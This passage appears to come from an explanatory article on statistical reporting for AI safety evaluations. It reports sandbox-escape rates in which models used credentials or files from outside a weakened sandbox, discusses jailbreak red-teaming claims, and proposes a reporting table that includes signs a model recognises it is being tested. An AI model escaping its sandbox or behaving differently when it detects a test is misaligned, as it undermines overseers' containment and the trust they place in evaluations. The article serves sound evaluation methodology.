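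Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 for sandbox escapes in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. Because the number of scenarios is published, readers can calculate that 3.1% is about 56 scenarios, with an exact confidence interval of 2.4% to 4.0% if the scenarios are independent. Mythos 5.2 clearly improved on Mythos 5.1, but its difference from Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios and could easily be chance. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so the 3.1% rate is weak evidence of how often the model would try to escape during ordinary work.

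Some near-zero results are reported without numbers. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Readers learn that testers looked for such a jailbreak and did not find one, but not how many attempts they made. As with other red teaming, even that number would not bound the failure rate in real use.

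### What a report needs to include

Counts are the most useful addition to a percentage because a reader can calculate an interval from them. They are also easy to provide, since the evaluator needed them to calculate the percentage. The table shows what a full report on System A might contain. Details that earlier sections didn't give are invented.

| Item | Entry for System A |
|---|---|
| Definition of a failure | An answer that breaks the written policy, with disputed cases listed separately |
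| Unit of exposure | One output, with one attempt |
| Source of the prompts | A random sample of 500 from last month's traffic |
| Use that the test does not cover | Prompts with attached files, 1% of traffic |
| System tested | Version, sampling settings, tools and safeguards, with any differences from the released product |
| Counts | 12 failures in 20,000 outputs, on 6 of 500 prompts with 40 outputs each |
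| Rate and 95% interval | 60 per 100,000 (21 to 200), from a beta-binomial model |
| Grader | A model flagged 12 outputs; reviewers confirmed all 12 and found no failures in 2,000 others |
| Signs of test recognition | How often the model's reasoning mentions a test, here and in real use |
| Check after release | The failure rate in the first month of use, measured with the same grader |
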